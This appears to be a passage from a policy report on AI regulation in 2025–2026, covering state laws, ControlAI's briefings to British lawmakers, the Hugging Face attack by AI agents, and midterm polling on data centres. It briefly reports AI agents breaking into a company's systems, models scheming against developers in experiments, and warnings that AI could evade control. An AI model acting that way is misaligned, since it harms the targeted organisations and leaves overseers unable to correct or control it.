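The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million for a company that had spent $1 billion on computing for its frontier models. The $10 million maximum in the June version was higher than the earlier one only for companies that had spent under $200 million.

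After failing to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, the industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had seen her draft, reported that in December Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with wording almost identical to SB 53.

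Legislative leaders regained some of what they had lost, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the June version on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. In return, legislators promised to pass her changes in the new year. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who will fund the office through fees.

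Critics blamed industry money. The American Prospect reported that the new wording was what large technology companies wanted and that they had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. But according to sources in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, her changes went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original wording to California's. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul explained the changes by saying that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

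These accounts are compatible. A company that already had to comply with SB 53 would gain from an identical law in New York, whatever a local trade group preferred, and a governor could sincerely want uniform rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). By then, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund had begun its campaign against Bores.

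California had already imposed most of the duties that the RAISE Act now places on large developers. But New York also gained its own enforcement powers, an office to use them and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. One of Transformer's sources therefore went too far in seeing little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill on the grounds that the same companies already had the same duties in California.

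### Illinois SB 315

Illinois started from the wording that California and New York had already adopted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template that includes the $500 million threshold. The Illinois law also counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

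Illinois then added the audit duty that both other states had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

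Auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with undemanding commitments could pass easily. Even so, no other state requires an outsider to check whether a developer keeps its commitments.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026), a blog post that cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Ten days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked its systems, so the disclosure can't have influenced the law.

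OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it over liability, unclear standards and its effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Particle News only summarises other outlets, but da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* also reports OpenAI's support.

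Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits. SB 315 has no ban on releasing dangerous models and no shutdown requirement, which may explain OpenAI's change of position. OpenAI may also have expected one set of state rules to become the national standard, or hoped that Congress would override the law before the audits began.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, promotes the AI industry as much as it restricts it. A National Assembly committee merged 19 bills to produce it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a mix of industrial promotion and baseline duties on safety, transparency and user protection. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the South Korean act bans no uses of AI outright.

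Most duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act depend on how people use a system. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, must have a plan to protect users, provide a way for people to intervene, and document their safety measures. Developers of generative AI must label some of its output. For "high-performance" systems, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, companies must manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)).

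The safety duties cover only high-performance systems that also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all these tests (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend a service. It can fine them up to 30 million won, about $20,300, but only if they ignore an order. It also promised at least a year of guidance before any enforcement (Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*).

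*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, praised the act's support for industry but criticized its labelling rules and computing threshold as blunt. But the act's fines were so small that companies had little reason to fight it hard.

### Whether developers' acceptance explains the laws

None of these laws refutes the opposition version, because none kept its main duties over the leading developers' objections. California and New York removed the duties that companies disliked most before the laws took effect. San Francisco Public Press cites both laws as proof that wealthy industries can get the legal wording they want despite broad public support for AI safety rules. In Illinois, two leading developers supported the bill, and in South Korea, the law's strictest duty applied to no one.

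New York legislators passed the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which banned the release of dangerous models, after industry groups had lobbied against it and while voters were paying little attention. A legislature can therefore pass such a ban without public pressure. Industry groups later succeeded with New York's governor, as they had with California's governor on SB 1047. Governors may be easier to persuade because they worry more about the whole state's economy and lobbyists have only one person to win over.

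The provisions cut in California are weaker evidence of the industry's power than they seem. Newsom's own experts had recommended an approach based on transparency, and Wiener knew the governor would veto a bill that went much further. Companies may have influenced Newsom, but he might have preferred a mild law anyway.

The rules that developers will accept can change. They accepted audits in Illinois in 2026, after California had removed an audit requirement that would not have applied until 2030. Once one state had a law, similar laws took developers less work to follow, and legislators could add a single new duty to wording that companies already knew. A weak first law might therefore make a stronger one easier to pass, even without much public attention. This is only one example, though, and developers might have resisted a duty that went further than checking whether they kept their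 own promises.

The state laws also fit both quiet politics and the secret Congress argument, since they passed by wide margins and contained little that the largest developers disliked. SB 1047 was prominent enough to get its own short documentary, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. SB 53 was less contested and became law, but it imposed fewer duties.

All three state laws name loss of control, so such rules can pass without voters thinking about the stakes of AGI. The laws' sponsors were thinking about at least some of those stakes. When Dixon asked about the worst possible outcome, Wiener talked about weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks and the electric grid. Such laws may therefore still depend on legislators and the groups advising them paying attention to the stakes of AGI.

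## Campaigns to inform lawmakers about superintelligence, and the case against them, 2024 to 2026

The people behind the state laws in California, New York and Illinois had thought about at least some of the stakes of AGI before they wrote their bills, but most legislators have not thought about them. ControlAI, the campaign group where Alfour started a lobbying programme, has spent two years trying to change that by meeting with legislators. It wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost everything. The campaign is a useful test of whether AI laws and treaties depend on elite attention, because ControlAI deliberately raised that attention, started on a known date and kept count.

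ControlAI (2026) argues that countries will not spend money and diplomatic effort on preventing superintelligence unless their leaders and voters understand the danger. It therefore proposes informing them first, then passing national bans, and then making an international agreement modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation.

### How the briefings work

ControlAI began with no contacts in the British Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the group's team there works.

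1. Staff email parliamentarians they have never met, and keep following up until someone answers.
2. They give a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually in pairs.
3. They start with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and hand over the list of people who signed it. The warning then comes from Nobel laureates and chief executives, not from a campaigner nobody has heard of.
4. They explain that developers train AI systems on data and do not write their behaviour line by line, and they describe experiments in which models schemed against their developers.
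5. They point out that companies must prove the safety of bridges, medicines and aircraft before anyone uses them.
6. They bring polls and newspaper articles as evidence that constituents care.
7. They ask the parliamentarian to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

Early on, staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement uses the word in reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. ControlAI counts signatories as people who recognise the extinction risk, but they don't have to say they think extinction is likely. The statement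 doesn't mention a ban. On the CeSIA scale, signing puts a politician somewhere between agreeing there is a problem and pushing for action.

### What lawmakers knew, and how many signed

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of ChatGPT. Their staff knew slightly more. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. These are her impressions, not survey results. People who accept a meeting about AI are probably more curious about it than those who don't. If so, Parliament as a whole knew even less, which supports Alfour's view that most policymakers have not heard the argument.

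About one in three of those first 70 or so signed. By early 2026 ControlAI put the rate at about one in two. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* breaks down the 140 introductory briefings she had given by February 2026. Of these, 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's larger figure of 279 lawmakers, from March 2026, includes lawmakers in other countries such as Canada and Germany. The group had also met staff in more than 90 US congressional offices.

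These figures all come from ControlAI. The nearest thing to an outside check is an assessment that two members of Torchbearer Community published on the Effective Altruism Forum, and they say it is not independent. Torchbearer works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft. The assessment is still useful because it shows what the figures include. Of the 125 people who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat in Westminster. The 48.5% sign-up rate leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting.

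Torchbearer counts at least 160 meetings. Even if all of them were first briefings, a 48.5% signing rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so some 45 people probably signed without a briefing. This fits García Martínez's account that support began to spread between colleagues once 40 or 50 had signed. Her claim that the message was spreading faster and faster fits less well with the later totals. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and had 125 in early May, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as more than 125 at the end of July. ControlAI may have shifted from collecting names to drafting amendments, or it may have already recruited the people who were easiest to persuade.

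Torchbearer also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The monthly rates below follow from its totals for four of the nine.

| Campaign | What politicians did | Number | Time | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | 8 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 4 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7 |
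| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 |

ControlAI recruited politicians quickly for a team of about three people working on a subject few politicians knew, but recruiting politicians does not by itself change the law. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 after around 200,000 people had written to their MPs. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had far less public support than either campaign.

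### From signatures to Parliament

ControlAI's supporters raised superintelligence in Parliament, where members also heard about the danger from other sources. When MPs debated AI in December 2025, the opening speaker thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate campaign group (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a Lords debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech and urged ministers to prohibit superintelligence in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that AI systems might evade human control.

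The minister, Lord Leong, answered that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether that let developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Three weeks later, in a debate that Lord Hunt opened by thanking ControlAI, several peers supported an international moratorium and others opposed it. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and another peer worried that a one-sided pause would help North Korea. The minister in that debate said she could not speculate about legislation.

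ControlAI then worked on legal texts with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed its statement. On 18 March he and MPs from several parties tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill about protecting essential services from cyberattack. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed it. The House of Commons had not considered it by early June, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

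Sobel's second text, a bill written by ControlAI, went much further. Introduced on 8 September, it would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. A US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do the same. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says Sobel's bill also provides for monitoring of superintelligence's precursors, new criminal offences punishable by prison, and a duty on the government to seek a global ban. It adds that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, mainly for lack of time and government support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach. That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed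 the milder statement, though the two groups may not overlap completely.

The government has not introduced the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024. When an MP asked about it in May 2026, the minister pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Westminster Brief. Ignorance of AGI can't explain the inaction, because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in a speech in early 2025 that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic". His government still did not legislate, which is evidence against the strong elite version of the claim. Its defenders could say that Kyle's colleagues in the Treasury and Downing Street mattered more, and that ControlAI had spent most of its time on backbenchers.

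On 19 October the British government tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. It says the details will be left to later regulations and consultation. If Parliament passes the amendment, Britain will have its first statutory powers aimed at AI developers.

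ControlAI deserves some credit for the government's amendment, but probably not much. The amendment came two years after the briefings began and three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Peers had also been pressing for changes to the same bill. Lord Clement-Jones had proposed emergency shutdown powers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Lord Tarassenko, who had opposed a moratorium in January, sought statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Kingdon's theory would explain the amendment as the result of an incident that opened a policy window when several proposals were already available. ControlAI had helped supply one of those proposals, but ministers wrote a different amendment.

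### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of such campaigns say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. The AI Now Institute made this argument about regulation in 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then said how worried they were about various risks.

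The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that one worry does not simply displace the other in a person's mind.

The Hoes and Gilardi study is weaker evidence about governments. It measured concern, not salience, and a few headlines are much less exposure than years of campaigning. Someone can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can legislate on both, because time that peers spend debating superintelligence is not available for biased hiring software. In ControlAI's experience, however, present harms led lawmakers towards the larger subject. García Martínez says the spread of sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate and want to understand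 AI more deeply.

### Leicht's case against raising salience

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht worries about what will happen if campaigns to raise attention succeed. He expects AI policy to become volatile.

He first argues that voters have trouble seeing what AI is doing. Benefits such as higher productivity and faster drug discovery are spread thinly, and few people will credit AI for them, while job losses in one place are much easier to notice. The dangers he considers most pressing, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act unpredictably, may give no clear warning before something goes wrong. Many of AI's critics also think the technology is a scam, so they are poorly placed to explain why it might be powerful and dangerous. He expects voters to blame AI for rising unemployment whatever the real cause.

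Politicians then fit the new issue into arguments they were already having. Sanders supports an AI pause as part of his attack on corporate power, and Senator Josh Hawley criticizes AI laboratories as part of his campaign against big technology companies. According to Leicht, the prospects of an AI rule will depend on whether voters accept the link between AI and these older arguments and on how angry they are about the economy, neither of which AI policy specialists can predict or control.

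He recommends different tactics for different subjects. For policies that need public attention or will get it anyway, such as large-scale redistribution if AI takes people's jobs, he thinks advocates should have good proposals ready that will suit politicians. They might, for example, persuade populists that a higher corporate income tax would be just as popular as a tax on AI usage, and better policy.

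Other policies need so much precision that a nearly right version could do harm. Leicht puts international treaties in this group, and probably safety rules for the most advanced models. He fears that heavy-handed safety rules would push companies to use their best models only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. He would settle such questions early and quietly, through compromise between industry and the groups that want regulation. He suggests both sides could use their political money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

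Leicht accepts that salience works well for stopping things, and cites the defeat of federal preemption in 2025. Its opponents only had to agree that they disliked it, and they have agreed much less about what should replace it. He also accepts that people who think catastrophe is very likely may reasonably prefer a volatile debate, because they have little to lose from it.

Sobel's bill has the sort of imprecision Leicht has in mind. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. A developer could struggle to know in advance whether a model would meet that test, and a government might apply it to an ordinary hacking tool. But the wording came from ControlAI rather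 than from public anger, so a bill can be imprecise without voters having had any part in it.

### The replies

Leicht raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that companies do not want binding rules and will spend heavily to prevent them, so advocates must mobilise the public. He answers that the groups that want AI rules, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry, have money, ideas and sympathetic officials. Companies also know that public anger is coming, he argues, and a company that refuses to compromise now gains a few months without rules but risks much worse ones later.

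Quiet negotiation depends on companies believing in the threat of public pressure. If everyone kept quiet, as Leicht advises, that threat would be less credible, though he could reply that voters will pay attention to AI whatever campaigners do. American state laws partly support him. Two leading developers accepted audits in Illinois, but quiet negotiations in California and New York removed the duties that companies disliked most.

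The British record is worse for him. Torchbearer counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. In meetings at the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI exaggerates the imbalance, because ControlAI chose to lobby backbenchers and ministers have good reasons to meet companies. Still, it suggests that industry would have been heavily represented if the government had negotiated a quiet compromise. Ministers proposed no binding rule in those months, despite having promised one. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts this, although the government's hopes for economic growth might have produced the same result on their own.

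The second objection is that quiet bargaining leaves the public out. Leicht says this bothers him too, but he answers that voters elect representatives to work out solutions and can judge what they have done at the next presidential election. That is a fair description of most lawmaking, but it is less convincing when interest groups have paid to keep the subject out of campaigns, because voters can hardly judge a record that nobody has mentioned to them. It would also be no comfort if representatives made a mistake that a later government could not reverse.

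ControlAI's British work resembles what Leicht advises in that it consists mostly of private meetings with legislators. The group also asks constituents to write to legislators, and says that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have done so. But Torchbearer estimates that these emails directly produced only five to ten of the British signatures. ControlAI and Leicht disagree most over what to ask for. ControlAI wants a ban and a public commitment from each politician, while Leicht thinks public positions make compromise harder.

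### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most telling evidence would be a strict law passed over companies' opposition while public attention was low, because it would show that governments can restrain companies without pressure from voters. If legislators instead pass strict rules only after public attention has risen, the case for public pressure will be much stronger.

Another sign that pressure is working would be companies softening their positions as AI rises in the polls, even if they make the concessions in private. Companies usually publish letters on the bills they care about, so comparing the dates of those letters with the polls could show this. OpenAI supported audits in Illinois while AI was rising in importance to the public, but the bill was also milder than SB 1047, so this one example cannot show whether public pressure or the milder bill explains its support.

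Leicht's prediction about volatility is easier to test. If he is right, support for AI bills should follow inflation, unemployment and the president's popularity more closely than it follows AI accidents. Monthly polls and lists of bills' sponsors would be enough to check this over a few years. Testing his claim about precision would require comparing how often legislators or courts had to correct rules written under high and low attention. Britain's October amendment is a good candidate for the high-attention group because ministers drafted it quickly, after a summer of incidents, and gave themselves wide discretion.

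ControlAI's published figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show how many of its supporters would have taken up the subject anyway after MI5's warning or the Hugging Face attack. The group could easily test its briefings by listing the MPs it has not yet met, choosing half at random to approach first, and comparing the two halves' questions, amendments and votes a year later. Briefed MPs would talk to the others, so the comparison would understate the briefings' effect. The experiment would also show only whether briefings change what backbenchers do, and in Britain ministers decide which bills have time to pass.

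## AI agent incidents, the US midterms and the legislative response, July to December 2026

American politicians came under pressure over AI in the second half of 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, broke into a company's computers, and the heads of the leading developers then called for a slowdown. Voters were also turning against the data centres that AI runs on. These months are a second test of the theories. Unlike in 2023, legislators already had detailed proposals to use.

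- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack on its systems by AI agents, which turn out to be OpenAI's.
- **23 July:** House members introduce a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.
- **12 September:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace of development.
- **14 September:** President Trump rejects the idea.
- **23 September:** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence, with support from employees of AI companies.
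- **25 September:** Trump and Xi Jinping agree to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.
- **29 September:** Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **3 November:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- **19 November:** A new rule on chip exports takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen.
- **3 December:** Three bills on chip exports clear the last committee hurdle to joining the annual defence bill.

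### The Hugging Face attack as a focusing event

The attack met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, Hugging Face made it public within days, and people could easily see it as a sign of worse to come. But few voters had any dealings with Hugging Face, and the attack harmed no town or region. Under Birkland's theory, such an event would probably help mainly groups that already have a proposal.

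Several of the bills that followed seem to have older origins. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and safety assessments of AI developers. Sources disagree about when they introduced it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives July and cites a congressional record of 23 July, while Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June. Even the later date is only a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. The bill would create a new under secretary of commerce and a licensing system for auditors, and it probably took longer than a week to write, so most of the drafting probably came before the attack became public.

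In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar returned to a bill they first introduced in November 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act is a simpler text that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran could have written in a week. The most direct response was the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited Hugging Face when they announced it on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find and control AI agents, a milder step than the FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency powers.

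Kingdon's theory explains this sequence well. The attack gave new urgency to proposals that were already circulating, including the strongest. But it did not open the policy window very far. WLRN reported that the House had only one week in September to act before it left for the election campaign, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

### A call to slow down, and the president's refusal

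Amodei's essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him. Two days later Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

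Some AI company employees went further than their employers by signing a statement supporting the Sanders-Casar bill, the Associated Press reported. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

These events complicate the opposition version of the claim, because the heads of four leading developers asked for restraint and the US president refused. But agreeing with an essay commits a company to little, and none of the four endorsed a particular law by doing so. OpenAI's president also co-funded a super PAC that campaigned for light regulation.

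Trump's refusal also shows why elite attention to AGI doesn't always lead to rules. He had heard the warning about loss of control and dismissed it, but he took the prospect of a decisive national advantage seriously. He told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence".

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

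The 2026 accord resembles the promises seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. In both cases the White House responded to alarm with an agreement that did not need Congress, and the companies accepted duties they could later drop. The new accord gives more attention to outside checks, but Illinois will require these by law from 2028, so the companies may have agreed to little that they did not already expect to have to do.

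The administration dealt with electricity costs in the same way. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes a separate Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies made voluntary commitments on power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in local communities. Both pledges let the president say he had acted, but neither satisfied the Democrats campaigning on these subjects.

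### The dialogue with China

At the White House on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, while continuing to compete.

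After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an existing one to other major operations. It does not define "major", and neither side can check what the other's software does.

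The earlier treaties suggest that the leaders could agree on this so quickly because neither government gave up anything it was known to want. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reports that the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the summit. A promise to keep a person involved in major decisions would not stop the command. On the AI race, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", so a treaty limiting advanced AI would face much the same obstacle as the Baruch Plan.

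The incident channel could still help each government tell an accident from an attack, and talks among officials might later lead to a written agreement. But the dialogue began after two months of incidents and warnings, and by early December it had created no legal duty for either side.

### What moved in public opinion

In Reuters/Ipsos polling, about 62% of Americans thought AI could get out of control, much the same as a year earlier. In a Politico survey from the week of Amodei's essay, reported by Common Dreams, 63% said AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure includes everyone who saw anything from a "moderate" to a "certain" risk, so it does not show a rise from the 27% who told The Argument in June that extinction was likely. In the Politico survey, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted development to continue.

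Opinion about data centres changed much more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a panel of Americans the same questions in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. About 1,300 people answered in each wave, and 1,241 answered in both, according to its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
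|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) |
| AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) |

An interval that includes zero means the change could easily be sampling error. Only the change on data centres is clearly real. The intervals are wider than necessary because they treat the two waves as separate samples, though most people answered both. When the researchers compared each person's two answers, opposition to data centres had risen by 12.5 points, with an interval of 9.0 to 16.1. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

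The second wave ended three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, so the attack can't explain the shift. Something specific to data centres was changing people's minds, such as planned projects nearby, electricity prices or the campaigns of local groups, rather than a general rise in hostility to AI.

### What the exit poll measured

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor, for the widely quoted total of 56%, but sources differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as being about data centres, while Crowell & Moring describe it as being about "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, but that figure may come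 from the same survey, so it isn't necessarily independent confirmation. If the question combined AI and data centres, the results can't be used to distinguish voters who feared losing control of AI from those who feared larger electricity bills.

The 56% also can't be compared directly with the 6% who put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's June poll, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but can name only two as the most important. CBS News found that data centres were not the most important issue, and Nazzaro and Frazin put the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of them. The exit poll is good evidence that AI or its infrastructure had become a normal consideration for many voters, but poor evidence that most of them based their vote on it.

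### AGI or electricity bills

The best evidence of what people meant is their own explanations. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. The researchers then sorted the reasons that people gave in their own words.

| Reason | Share of respondents |
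|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Worse quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Even if everyone in the distrust group was thinking of AGI, fewer than half as many people were in that group as mentioned the environment. The one example quoted from the group asked for AI to be "proven safe" before wide use, which could cover loss of control but also many other concerns.

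Utility bills ranked lower among opponents' reasons than campaigners' accounts would suggest. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. But he was talking to voters in one region, and some people whom the researchers counted under quality of life also mentioned energy. Together, the answers suggest that most opponents were worried about effects close to home, of which cost was only one.

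Local worries about data centres partly overlapped with distrust of AI. CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that a voter can see and vote against. That makes it a possible outlet for fears about jobs or powerful companies, as the head of one AI safety group told Nazzaro and Frazin. But nobody has shown that fear of losing control of AI was a large part of the opposition.

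### How many ballot measures passed

Reports of the local votes on data centres on 3 November give several totals, mainly because they count different things. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the results for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. There were 41 measures, and they came out as follows:

- Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them.
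- Voters defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them.
- Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, defeated one measure that would have added a review of projects such as data centres.

Therefore, 27 restrictive measures passed, and voters took the restrictive side in 40 contests. Crowell & Moring confuses the two when it says that voters "passed over 40 ballot measures". The figure of 33 comes from an early count in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which reported the day after the election that at least 33 places had voted to keep data centres out. Landes later repeated it as the number of restrictive measures that had passed. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives 46 of 47, which includes six votes from earlier in the year.

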